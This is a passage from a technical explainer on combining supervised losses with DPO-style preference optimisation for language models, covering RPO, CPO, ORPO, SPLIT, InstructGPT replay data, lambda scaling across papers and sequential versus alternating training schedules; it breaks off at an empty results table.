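A lambda of 1 prevents the collapse into "Yes", but the model then favours "No" over "Never" less than it did before training. A lambda of 0.1 keeps a little of the preference and lets "Yes" gain a little. Real networks can change in many directions, so they can usually satisfy both losses better than this. The two losses conflict most on the pairs that cause the most displacement, which are also the pairs that most need the supervised term.

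### A pull towards the data

The supervised term is easy to mistake for a leash that holds the model near its starting point. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows that minimising the supervised loss is equivalent to minimising a KL divergence from the training answers to the model:

$$\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{data}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{data}}}\big[\log \pi_{\text{data}}(y \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

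The first logarithm doesn't depend on the model, and the second gives the supervised loss. Unlike the KL penalty in reinforcement learning, this divergence doesn't involve the reference model. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025) identifies a related gap in ordinary supervised fine-tuning, where the KL term in the objective is constant with respect to the model and so doesn't limit the updates. The paper's remedy is a lower learning rate.

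If another model wrote the chosen answers in an unfamiliar style, the supervised term moves the trained model towards that style. Lambert reviews experiments in which the loss of old abilities closely followed the distance between the trained model and the initial one, with an $R^2$ of 0.96. In those experiments, supervised training on outside data moved models further than reinforcement learning did. A supervised term can therefore cause some capability loss as well as prevent some. This risk is smaller when the model wrote the chosen answers itself, as it did for most problems in Pang's experiments.

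The supervised term also constrains the model less tightly than the three-answer example suggests. In that example, raising the probability of a to 1 leaves no probability for c. But a 200-token answer with an average loss of 0.5 nats per token has a log-probability of −100, so other answers hold practically all the probability both before and after training. The term constrains the model one token at a time. A loss of 0.5 nats corresponds to a typical probability of 0.61 for the next token of the chosen answer, which leaves 0.39 for all other tokens at that position. The term acts directly only on text that begins like a chosen answer. If the model starts differently, any benefit has to come through the shared weights.

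### Deriving the supervised term from caution about rewards

Pang's group added the supervised term because it worked. Liu and colleagues derived it, starting from the problem that preference data leave many rewards possible. Their method, Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO), begins by judging each model under the least favourable reward that still fits the data reasonably well:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{r}\;\Big\{\eta\;\mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x,y) - r(x,y_0) - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\,\big] + \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}(r)\Big\}$$

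Here $y$ is an answer from the model $\pi$, and $y_0$ is an answer from a fixed baseline. The derivation subtracts the baseline's reward because comparisons provide information only about differences between rewards. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}(r)$ is the Bradley-Terry loss, which is large when the reward $r$ fits the comparisons poorly. The parameter $\eta$ sets the weight of the model's reward relative to this loss.

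One can think of the inner minimum as an adversary that picks the reward. If the model puts half its probability on c, the adversary can give c the lowest reward allowed without fitting the comparisons any worse, since none of them involves c. If the model and the baseline both always answer a, their rewards cancel whatever the adversary picks. Copying the baseline is therefore safe, and departing from it helps only where the comparisons support the departure.

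The second step swaps the maximum and the minimum, which a minimax theorem permits under certain conditions. For each fixed reward, the inner problem is now to maximise reward minus penalty. This is the problem from the derivation of DPO, whose best solution $\pi_r$ is known. Its maximum value is $\beta \log Z(x)$, so what remains is

$$\min_{r}\;\Big\{\eta\;\mathbb{E}\big[\,\beta \log Z(x) - r(x,y_0)\,\big] + \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}(r)\Big\}$$

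The last step replaces $r(x,y_0)$ with the formula for the reward from the derivation of DPO. The two $\log Z(x)$ terms cancel, the reference model's log-probability is a constant and drops out, and the Bradley-Terry loss turns into the DPO loss. With the model in training in place of $\pi_r$, the result is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \eta\beta\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y_0 \mid x)\big]$$

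The adversary becomes a supervised loss on the baseline's answers. Liu's group used the chosen answers as the baseline, which gives the combined loss. The derivation requires the KL penalty, even though the penalty doesn't appear in the result. Without it, the solution to the inner problem would put all the probability on the highest-reward answer, and the substitution in the last step would be impossible.

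The formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer instead of a per-token average, so in the notation used here lambda is $\eta\beta T$. Both weights in the gradient now contain beta, so it cancels from their ratio. With the paper's $\eta$ of 0.005, the supervised push starts at 1% of the preference push and equals it at a margin of 5.3, regardless of beta or answer length. Even this small addition kept the chosen answers notably more likely than under DPO in two models of about 7 billion parameters.

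### What the theorem guarantees

Liu and colleagues prove that RPO's average reward falls short of a competing model's by at most an amount that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of preference pairs. Apart from logarithmic factors, four times as much data halves the bound. The proof needs these assumptions:

- **True reward.** People's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. The true reward belongs to the class of rewards under consideration, all of which lie between 0 and some maximum $R$.
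- **Coverage.** The comparisons cover the kinds of answers that the competing model gives. They need not cover every possible answer. In the three-answer example, the theorem can promise to match a model that always answers a. It promises nothing relative to a model that always answers c.
- **Regularity.** The class of rewards is compact and satisfies a form of convexity, so that swapping the maximum and minimum is valid. Linear reward models qualify. The rewards that a neural network can represent do not form a convex set in general, so for a language model the equivalence is an idealisation.

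The result also concerns the exact minimum of the loss, not the point where a training run stops. The bound is loose because it contains the factor $(1+e^R)^2$, which is about 14 for a maximum reward of 1 and about 22,000 for a maximum of 5. The result is better read as a reason to expect the supervised term to help than as a prediction of how much.

**The theorem bounds lost reward on the prompts in the preference data. It says nothing about accuracy on unrelated tasks.**

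Liu's group extends the bound to new prompts, but only where the training prompts cover them. The extension multiplies the bound by the largest ratio between how common a prompt is in the new setting and how common it was in training. If some kind of prompt is 100 times as common in the new setting, the bound is at least 100 times weaker, and there is no bound for prompts that never occurred in training. Even where the bound applies, it limits the loss in reward, which is how much people would like the answers, and not the loss in accuracy.

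To check coverage, the researchers converted the prompts from training and from two chat benchmarks into 1,536-dimensional vectors, reduced these to two dimensions, and found that the two sets overlapped. This is weak evidence, because sets that overlap in two dimensions may be far apart in the original 1,536. Both benchmarks also consist largely of the kind of open-ended requests found in preference data.

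Protecting other tasks directly would require supervised text that contains them. Ouyang and colleagues used such text when they mixed pretraining data into InstructGPT's training. Liu's group distinguishes that imitation loss from the supervised term, which imitates the chosen answers instead of pretraining text.

### Other losses with the same aim

Several other methods combine an imitation loss with a preference loss, and the differences in their formulas change what the model learns. Not all such additions stay in use, and Lambert observes that many regularisation techniques are used in one generation of models and dropped in the next.

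**Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO)** comes from machine translation. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, noticed that human reference translations were often worse than those of strong models, so imitating the references would limit a model's quality. For each sentence they took a human translation and two machine translations, and used two scoring models to pick the best as the chosen answer and the worst as the rejected one. Their loss is

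$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \beta\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big) - \log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

The first part of the CPO loss is DPO with a reference model that gives every answer the same probability, so the reference terms cancel. To justify this choice of reference, the paper proves that the resulting loss is an upper bound, up to a constant, on a DPO loss whose reference is an ideal model that matches the chosen answers perfectly. But that ideal model is the goal of training, not its starting point, so CPO doesn't measure how far the model has drifted from where it began. The supervised part comes from a constraint that keeps the model close to the distribution of chosen answers.

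Dropping the reference model saves memory and time, although Lambert points out that developers can get much of this saving by computing the reference probabilities once and storing them. Without the reference model, the margin also no longer starts at 0. A longer answer usually has a lower total log-probability, so the loss initially treats a long chosen answer as badly ranked. This matters less in translation, where competing answers have similar lengths. *Cross-Preference Learning for Sentence-Level and Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) still builds on the CPO formula.

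**Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO)**, the method of Hong's group, starts from supervised training and adds a mild preference term. It replaces the probability of an answer with $P(y)$, the geometric mean of its token probabilities, and compares odds:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} - \mu\,\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\text{odds}(y_w)}{\text{odds}(y_l)}\right), \qquad \text{odds}(y) = \frac{P(y)}{1 - P(y)}$$

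ORPO has no reference model and no separate supervised stage beforehand. In the paper, the supervised loss has weight 1 and the preference loss has a weight $\mu$ between 0.1 and 0.25. This is equivalent to giving the preference loss weight 1 and the supervised loss a weight $\lambda$ between 4 and 10.

Using odds multiplies each answer's gradient by $1/(1-P(y))$. This factor rises with the answer's probability, from 1.1 when $P(y)$ is 0.1 to 10 when $P(y)$ is 0.9, although the paper wrongly describes it as amplifying the gradient when the probability is low. The preference term therefore pushes hardest on answers that already have a high probability. For rejected answers this may be an advantage, because pushing down improbable ones causes the most squeezing.

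These losses have similar formulas but weight the supervised term very differently. The next table compares the upward push on the chosen answer with the downward push on the rejected one at the start of training, assuming both answers have 200 tokens and a typical token probability of 0.5.

| Loss | Settings | Upward push divided by downward push |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | any beta | 1 |
| RPO | $\eta = 0.005$, any beta | 1.01 |
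| DPO plus supervised term (Pang and colleagues) | $\beta = 0.1$, $\lambda = 1$ | 1.1 |
| ORPO | $\mu = 0.1$ | 11 |
| CPO | $\beta = 0.1$ | 21 |

RPO and Pang's loss add a small supervised correction to preference training, while ORPO and CPO are closer to supervised training with a small preference correction. A result from one kind is therefore weak evidence about the other, even when both papers describe their method as adding a supervised loss to a preference loss.

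**DPO-Positive** has no supervised loss. Pal and colleagues designed it in 2024 to add a penalty only when the chosen answer falls below its probability under the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(m - \beta\kappa\,\max(0,\,-d(y_w))\big)$$

While $d(y_w)$ is positive, DPO-Positive is the same as plain DPO. When it is negative, the upward push on the chosen answer becomes $1+\kappa$ times the downward push on the rejected one. Unlike a supervised term, the extra push is inside the sigmoid, so it fades with the rest of the preference loss. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues that the loss can still reach its minimum by driving the rejected answer's probability to zero while the chosen answer's is merely above zero. The three-answer example shows this. The model with half its probability on c puts the other 0.5 on a, which is above the reference value of 0.45, so there is no penalty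 and the tie remains. DPO-Positive can slow the fall of a chosen answer's probability during training, but it doesn't determine where the remaining probability goes.

DPOP usually refers to DPO-Positive, but *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) uses the abbreviation for a loss that penalises the answer the reference model would give if it always picked the most likely token. That answer is close to the text that squeezing tends to reinforce.

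**SPLIT** applies the supervised loss to both answers. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, developed it for steering, which changes a model's behaviour with small updates to its weights or internal activations. They separate a model's preference for a concept from its utility, the ability to write a coherent answer that fits the task. A glowing restaurant review and a scathing one show opposite preferences but equal utility. The paper therefore measures utility by the total probability of the two answers and preference by the difference between their losses:

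$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPLIT}} = \lambda_p \mathcal{L}_p + \lambda_n \mathcal{L}_n + \gamma\,\max\big(0,\;\theta - (\mathcal{L}_n - \mathcal{L}_p)\big)$$

$\mathcal{L}_p$ and $\mathcal{L}_n$ are the supervised losses on the answers with and without the target concept, which serve as the chosen and rejected answers. Here $\theta$ is a target for the gap between the two losses, not the model's weights. When the gap is below the target, training pushes the chosen answer up with strength $\lambda_p + \gamma$ and, if $\gamma > \lambda_n$, pushes the rejected answer down with net strength $\gamma - \lambda_n$. When the gap is above the target, the preference term switches off and training makes both answers more likely.

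With a target of 2, equal supervised weights and a large enough $\gamma$, the three-answer example ends at 0.88 for a, 0.12 for b and 0 for c. SPLIT removes c, which nobody judged, and keeps some of b, the rejected answer. This suits a pair of reviews that differ only in tone, where the rejected answer is still good text. It suits safety training less well if the rejected answer gives instructions for causing harm, since the loss would train the model to keep some probability on them. Xu, Wu and colleagues mainly tested the control of single attributes and left safety-critical content largely unexplored. Their measure of utility also covers only the two answers in each pair, so a high score doesn't show that the model has kept its other abilities.

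## Which supervised data should be used, and how much should they count?

The supervised term can train the model to imitate any text, and the choice of text determines which abilities it protects. Training on the chosen answers from the preference pairs keeps those answers likely. Replay data can protect abilities absent from the preference pairs, such as French, and on-policy answers keep the model close to its existing way of responding. A developer can combine these sources, and each needs a weight.

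### Replay data in InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Their version with replay data, PPO-ptx, maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y) - \beta\,(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{pretraining}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(z)\big]$$

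The first part is the reward minus the penalty for drifting from the reference model. The second raises the probability of passages $z$ drawn at random from GPT-3's pretraining text. The researchers used a beta of 0.02 and a lambda of 27.8. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models, with and without worked examples in the prompt.

| Test | Examples in prompt | GPT-3 | Supervised training only | PPO | PPO-ptx |
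|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading) | yes | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| SQuADv2 | no | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | yes | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| DROP | no | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English | yes | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| French to English | no | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | yes | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

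With examples in the prompt, replay recovered all of the performance lost on SQuADv2 and about three quarters of that lost on DROP and translation. On HellaSwag, the model scored higher than GPT-3. Without examples, replay recovered only 2 of the 14 points lost on DROP. The paper lists SQuADv2 among the tests where PPO-ptx still lagged behind GPT-3, but for the largest model that is true only without examples.

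The researchers tried a simpler fix on the model with 1.3 billion parameters, a stronger penalty for drifting from the original GPT-3. They raised beta as far as 2.0, 100 times the normal value, but scores on SQuADv2 and DROP never fully recovered, and the reward fell sharply. This is probably because the penalty applies only to answers the model writes to prompts from OpenAI's customers, so a model can stay close to GPT-3 on those prompts and still change on reading tests. Replay text covers far more kinds of writing.

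Replay also has drawbacks. Ouyang's group used eight pretraining examples for every training episode, which doubled the training time. With only four, the loss on pretraining text often rose during training despite the extra term. Replay also protected the 1.3-billion-parameter model less when the researchers trained it for twice as long. The model's scores on SQuADv2 and DROP started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below them.

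Replay can also bring back behaviour that alignment training was meant to remove. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the smallest GPT-3 gave answers that were both true and informative 19% of the time. PPO raised this to 52%, but PPO-ptx reached only 29%. The largest model kept most of the improvement, scoring 25% before alignment training, 75% with PPO and 69% with PPO-ptx. Pretraining text contains many misconceptions, and training on more of it may strengthen them along with reading skills.

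### Supervised terms in later recipes

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, used the same idea for a model with about a trillion parameters. *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes an auxiliary "PTX loss", credited to the InstructGPT paper, that the company added during reinforcement learning. Moonshot trained the model to imitate high-quality samples that its staff had selected by hand, whereas InstructGPT replayed random pretraining passages. The stated aims were to stop the model from forgetting valuable data and from overfitting to the limited set of tasks in reinforcement learning. According to the report, the term substantially improved generalisation across domains. But it gives neither the term's weight alongside this claim nor scores from a run without the term, so outsiders can't tell how large the benefit was.

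It is unclear whether Moonshot still uses the PTX loss. The account of reinforcement learning in *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives a revised objective without it and doesn't mention removing it. The main stated change is a new rule that ignores tokens whose probability has moved too far since the model wrote the answer. Both Kimi objectives also penalise change from the previous version of the model, which limits each round of training, but small changes can still add up to a large drift over many rounds. In Kimi K2, the PTX loss was the only part of the objective tied to a fixed body of text.

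Meta's Llama 3 (2024) is the best-known large model trained with a supervised term in a DPO-style loss. The term trains the model to imitate the chosen answers, so it addresses likelihood displacement more than forgotten skills. *AIPO* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites Llama 3 and the work of Pang's group as precedents for its own supervised term.

Researchers now also mix supervised losses into reinforcement learning, mostly to teach reasoning that the model would not discover alone. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys several methods that train on expert demonstrations and the model's own attempts at once. A gain from such a method is not evidence that the supervised loss protects older abilities.

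### The model's own answers

Training a model to imitate its own answers sounds pointless, and at first it is. If the answers are a large, unselected sample from the current model, the average gradient of the supervised loss is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The picture changes if the developer collects the answers once, from the reference model, and keeps them. The supervised loss over whole answers is then

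$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) + \text{constant}$$

Unlike a supervised term on the chosen answers, this term pulls the model back toward its starting point, and the pull grows from zero as the model moves away.

The three-answer example makes the difference concrete. The reference model gave a, b and c probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and the only comparison put a above b. Adding a supervised loss on samples from the reference model to DPO, with a beta of 0.1, gives these best solutions:

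| Text for the supervised term | Lambda | $\pi(a)$ | $\pi(b)$ | $\pi(c)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer | any positive value | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reference model's answers | 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Reference model's answers | 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

When the reference model's answers are the supervised data, c stays at exactly 0.10 for any value of lambda. The preference loss moves probability only between a and b, and lambda determines how much. A developer would want this if c were a harmless answer that nobody had judged. If c were harmful, the chosen answer would be the better target. A large lambda also blocks most of the change that the preference training was supposed to make.

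Jiang and colleagues describe RPO, which Liu's group developed, as DPO with a supervised loss on samples from the base model. RPO's derivation allows that baseline, but Liu's group used the chosen answers in its experiments.

Developers more often have the model write several answers, rank them, and use the best and worst as a preference pair. The supervised term then trains the model to imitate a good answer that it was already fairly likely to give. Shen's group measured how much this matters using Mistral-7B-Instruct and prompts from UltraFeedback, whose original answers come from various models.

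| Source of the pair | Log-probability of chosen answer (nats) | Per token | Log-probability of rejected answer (nats) | Per token | Similarity of the two answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other models | −361.5 | −1.140 | −461.1 | −1.927 | 0.64 |
| Mistral itself | −107.8 | −0.268 | −110.4 | −0.271 | 0.86 |

A loss of 1.140 nats corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.32, and a loss of 0.268 to 0.76. In the second case, the supervised term has much less to change, so it disturbs the model less. The rejected answers are also far more likely under the model, which should reduce squeezing. But the two answers in each pair are more alike, and displacement is greatest for pairs that the model represents similarly. Shen's group measured sentence similarity with a separate model rather than from Mistral's own representations, so the size of this drawback is uncertain.

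The researchers also trained on both kinds of pair, using the same ranking model for each. Self-written pairs raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark, from 16.4% to 25.2%. The answers also grew about 35% longer, and judges tend to favour longer answers. After the benchmark's correction for length, the win rate rose from 20.8% to 23.7%.

Training on on-policy answers protects only the capabilities that the prompts cover. To protect the model's algebra skills, for example, the developer would have to give the starting model algebra problems and save its answers as replay data.

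### Comparing lambda across papers

A lambda of 1 on the supervised loss can be a slight correction in one paper and an overwhelming one in another, most commonly because some papers average the loss over the tokens of an answer and others sum it. For a 200-token answer with a loss of 0.8 nats per token, the averaged loss is 0.8 and the summed loss is 160, so a lambda of 1 on the average is equivalent to a lambda of 0.005 on the sum.

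For a 50-token answer, a weight of 1 on the average supervised loss per token is equivalent to a weight of 0.02 on the summed loss. This conversion factor depends on the answer's length, so no single factor works for a dataset with answers of different lengths. Summing lets long answers dominate because every token has the same weight, while averaging gives every answer the same weight, so a token in a 50-token answer counts four times as much as one in a 200-token answer.

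Papers do not always make clear whether they sum the supervised loss over tokens or average it. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, write it as a sum, but they report that with a lambda of 0.5 the supervised term was about as large as the DPO loss at the start of training. The DPO loss starts at 0.693, so the supervised loss must have been about 1.4, which is plausible as an average per token but too small to be a sum for answers of this length. Shen's group found an average of 1.14 and a sum of 361.5 for chosen answers from the same dataset, although with a different model. Yuan's group therefore almost certainly used the average, and a reader who took the formula literally would apply a weight hundreds of times too strong.

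Beta matters as well, because it scales the preference gradient. For standard DPO with an averaged supervised loss, the supervised push on the chosen answer starts at this fraction of the preference push:

$$\frac{\lambda/T}{\beta/2} = \frac{2\lambda}{\beta T}$$

The next table applies this to published settings, assuming a 200-token answer. The rows for Yuan and colleagues also assume a beta of 0.01, which they used in their direct comparison of methods.

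| Source | Published weight | Beta | Lambda on the average | Supervised push divided by preference push at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (RPO) | $\eta = 0.005$, times beta, on the sum | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Shen and colleagues (DPO runs) | 0.2 to 0.6 on the average | 0.1 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.02 to 0.06 |
| Yuan and colleagues, best setting | 0.03 on the average | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
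| Pang and colleagues | 1 on the average | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Yuan and colleagues, highest setting | 0.5 on the average | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Xu and colleagues (CPO) | 1 on the sum | 0.1 | 200 | 20 |

Comparing lambda alone can be misleading, even after conversion to the average. Yuan et al.'s best setting has a smaller lambda than RPO's, but its supervised push is three times as strong relative to the preference loss because its beta is ten times smaller. The table omits InstructGPT's coefficient of 27.8 because it weights pretraining text against a reward model's scores, whose units are arbitrary.

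### A sweep of lambda

Yuan's group compared its own method with DPO plus a supervised loss. The researchers first ran supervised fine-tuning on Llama-3-8B with about 200,000 conversations, then ran DPO on about 61,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback. They added the supervised loss on the chosen answers with a lambda of 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5. A lambda of 0.03 gave the best result on AlpacaEval 2.0.

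| Method | Win rate, corrected for length (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Agreement rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.3 | 21.9 | 55.9 |
| DPO plus supervised term, $\lambda = 0.03$ | 26.1 | 21.9 | 56.3 |

The win rate is the share of 805 prompts on which GPT-4, as judge, preferred the model's answer to one from GPT-4 itself. The agreement rate is the share of held-out preference pairs in which the model gave the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one.

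The supervised term improved one measure by 1.8 points and did not improve the raw win rate. With 805 prompts, a raw win rate of 22% has a standard error of about 1.5 points from sampling alone. The researchers also chose the best of five settings using the same benchmark they reported, which favours the supervised term. Their own method, which ignores the reference model on pairs where that model prefers the rejected answer, reached a win rate of 28.8% after correction for length and 28.5% raw.

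With a lambda of 0.03 and a beta of 0.01, the supervised term should have only a small effect. Its push on a 200-token answer stays weaker than the preference push until the gap between the two answers has widened by about 420 nats.

The sweep's upper limit was chosen for a doubtful reason. Yuan's group stopped at 0.5 because the two losses were then about equal in size, and it did not want the supervised loss to dominate. But training follows gradients, and the size of a loss is a poor guide to the size of its gradient. At a weight of 0.5, the supervised gradient at the start of training was still only about half the size of the preference gradient for a 200-token answer, and about a third for a 300-token answer. The sweep therefore provides little evidence about larger weights.

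Shen's group got a similar result with DPO on a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model. At lambdas of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the supervised term had only a marginal effect on performance. It helped more with a modified DPO loss that requires a wider gap on pairs the reference model already ranks correctly. That loss lowered the probability of the chosen answers during training. Adding the supervised term largely prevented this drop, and the model won more comparisons at a given answer length.

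**A chat win rate can rise while a model loses capabilities such as mathematics.** It measures only whether a judge likes the answers to open-ended requests. Yuan and colleagues ran six tests of knowledge and reasoning on DPO, their own method and one other, but didn't run them on DPO with the supervised term. For Mistral-7B, the average over the six tests rose from 52.4 to 55.0 after plain DPO, while accuracy on GSM8K, a mathematics test, fell from 34.6 to 31.5. A supervised term might have prevented that fall or deepened it. The weight that best protects mathematics could also be very different from 0.03.

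### Forgetting caused by the supervised term

One objection to the supervised term is that supervised training also causes forgetting. InstructGPT's supervised stage lowered the DROP score without examples in the prompt from 27.5 to 15.8, before any reinforcement learning. With examples, the score did not fall, so the training may have changed how the model words its answers more than how well it reads. But the translation score fell from 39.9 to 35.1 even with examples.

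Lin, Wang and colleagues reply in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (ICLR 2026) that much of this damage comes from training too aggressively. When they fine-tuned models on specialised subjects, a smaller learning rate, which makes each update to the model smaller, greatly reduced the loss of general ability, while performance on those subjects stayed about the same.

A smaller learning rate did not always prevent capability loss, so Lin's group compared other remedies, including penalizing large weight changes, training only a small set of added weights (LoRA), and averaging the weights of different models. The group's own method, TALR, changes how much each token counts in the supervised loss. TALR gave the best balance, but no method eliminated the trade-off. In practice, it makes sense to try a small learning rate first and add TALR if that isn't enough.

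These experiments used only supervised training, so the advice applies only partly to a combined loss. The two losses share one learning rate, so lowering it also slows the preference training, and the developer may need more steps to get the same change in behaviour. Lowering lambda reduces the effect of the supervised loss without slowing the preference training, but it protects the chosen answers less.

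The learning rate may also matter mainly because it affects how far the model moves. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) compared Muon and AdamW, two optimisers (algorithms that turn gradients into weight changes). Muon spread its changes over more of the model but did not cause systematically more forgetting. Forward KL, a measure of how far a model's output probabilities have moved, tracked forgetting more closely than the learning rate or the size of the weight changes did. The relationship was clear in models with 1.2 billion parameters. In the Qwen3 model it was weaker when forgetting was measured by the loss, although a larger KL generally went with worse results on six tasks.

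Developers can therefore monitor forward KL while they adjust lambda and the learning rate. A stronger drift penalty failed in InstructGPT, which suggests measuring forward KL on prompts for the abilities developers want to keep, as well as on the prompts in the preference data.

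## Should the two objectives be trained together or one after the other?

The combined loss applies both objectives at every training step. Developers can also apply them at different times or to different copies of the model.

| Schedule | How it works |
|---|---|
| In sequence | Finish training on one loss, then train on the other |
| Summed | Update the model on the weighted sum of both losses at every step |
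| Alternating | Use one loss at each step and keep switching between them |
| Merged | Train one copy of the model on each loss, then combine their weights |

Developers usually do supervised training first, then DPO. They can also combine sequential and joint training, as Meta did with Llama 3 by following this order and adding a supervised term to the DPO stage.

The worry about a sequence is that the second stage undoes the first, since the DPO loss measures nothing outside the preference pairs.

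### A lower bound for training in sequence

Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, proved that on some datasets a sequence never reaches a good compromise, however long it runs. They give DPO a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, give the supervised loss the rest, and measure how far a model is from the best weighted sum:

$$G(\theta) = w f_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) + (1-w) f_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) - \min_{\theta'}\big[w f_{\text{DPO}}(\theta') + (1-w) f_{\text{SFT}}(\theta')\big]$$

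Dividing the weighted sum by $w$ gives the combined loss with a lambda of $(1-w)/w$, so the paper's weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 correspond to lambdas of 3, 1 and 0.33.

The theorem concerns $T$ steps of DPO followed by $T$ supervised steps. For some datasets and any such $w$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[G(\hat\theta_{\text{seq}})\big] = \Omega(1)$$

In words, the expected gap stays above some positive constant as $T$ grows.

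The proof uses a model with a single adjustable number $\theta$, one preference pair and one supervised example. The two losses simplify to

$$f_{\text{DPO}} = \log\big(1+e^{\theta/2+5}\big), \qquad f_{\text{SFT}} = \log\big(1+e^{-\theta/2}\big)$$

DPO pushes $\theta$ down and supervised training pushes it up. The equally weighted average of the two losses is lowest at $\theta = -5$, where each loss is 2.58. Training starts at $\theta = 0$, and a long DPO stage takes $\theta$ below −10. The supervised gradient is steep there, so each supervised step moves $\theta$ up at least as far as the corresponding DPO step moved it down. $\theta$ therefore ends at 0 or above, where the DPO loss is at least 5.01 and the average is at least 2.85. Longer training doesn't help, because it lengthens both stages.

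This shows only that some datasets are bad, because Fernando and colleagues built the two examples to conflict. If one model can satisfy both losses, the second stage doesn't have to undo the first. When they compared their real datasets, they found some signs of inconsistent labels, but nothing as adversarial as the constructed example.

The theorem also assumes a softmax-linear model, in which each answer has a fixed list of features and its score is their inner product with $\theta$. This describes a language model in which training changes only the last layer, whereas ordinary fine-tuning changes the features too.

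The order also matters. Fine-tuning an already aligned model on new material puts supervised training after DPO, the reverse of the usual order. In the usual order, the supervised model becomes DPO's reference model, which changes the DPO loss, so the proof doesn't carry over directly.

### Two ways of alternating

Summing the losses avoids the problem, but with separate datasets the computer has to process two batches at every step and hold the intermediate results for both. ALRIGHT, the first of two algorithms from Fernando's group, needs only one:

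1. Pick DPO with probability $w$, and the supervised loss otherwise.
2. Draw a batch from the dataset for that loss.
3. Update the model on that loss alone, and repeat.

On average, the update follows the gradient of the weighted sum. With a $w$ of 0.25, training takes about three supervised steps for every DPO step. For the same softmax-linear model, ALRIGHT's expected gap after $T$ steps provably shrinks at least as fast as $\log T/\sqrt{T}$, up to a constant. Going from 10,000 steps to a million makes the bound about seven times smaller.

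Choosing at random adds noise, and it ignores how well the model is already doing. MAXRIGHT chooses according to progress:

1. Before the main run, train on each loss separately to estimate the lowest value it can reach.
2. At each step, compute both losses on new batches and subtract those lowest values.
3. Multiply the DPO gap by $w$ and the supervised gap by $1-w$.
4. Update the model on the loss with the larger weighted gap.

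MAXRIGHT stops favouring either objective when the weighted gaps are equal, that is, when the DPO gap is lambda times the supervised gap. It does not minimise the combined loss and, unlike ALRIGHT, it has no convergence proof. To save memory and time, the researchers computed both losses only every ten steps and reused the last known value in between. When they computed both only every 1,000 steps, a one-billion-parameter model swung back and forth between the two objectives.

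The two losses can also alternate at coarser intervals. *LookAlike* (2025) trained a model to write plausible wrong answers for mathematics multiple-choice questions, and found that quality declined after a few passes of DPO. To counter this, it switched between the supervised loss and DPO, either every batch or every full pass, and rebuilt the preference pairs with the current model after each supervised phase.

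### Results on Llama-3-8B

Fernando and colleagues tested their algorithms on Llama-3-8B with 24,000 instructions answered by GPT-4 and 6,000 preference pairs from HH-RLHF. Here the sequential runs used the common order, supervised training and then DPO. These runs split four passes through the data between the two stages as 3 and 1, 2 and 2, or 1 and 3, to match the three lambdas. The win rate is the share of HH-RLHF test prompts on which GPT-4 Turbo preferred the model's answer to the dataset's chosen answer.

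| Schedule | Win rate (%), $\lambda=3$ | $\lambda=1$ | $\lambda=0.33$ | MMLU (%), $\lambda=3$ | $\lambda=1$ | $\lambda=0.33$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
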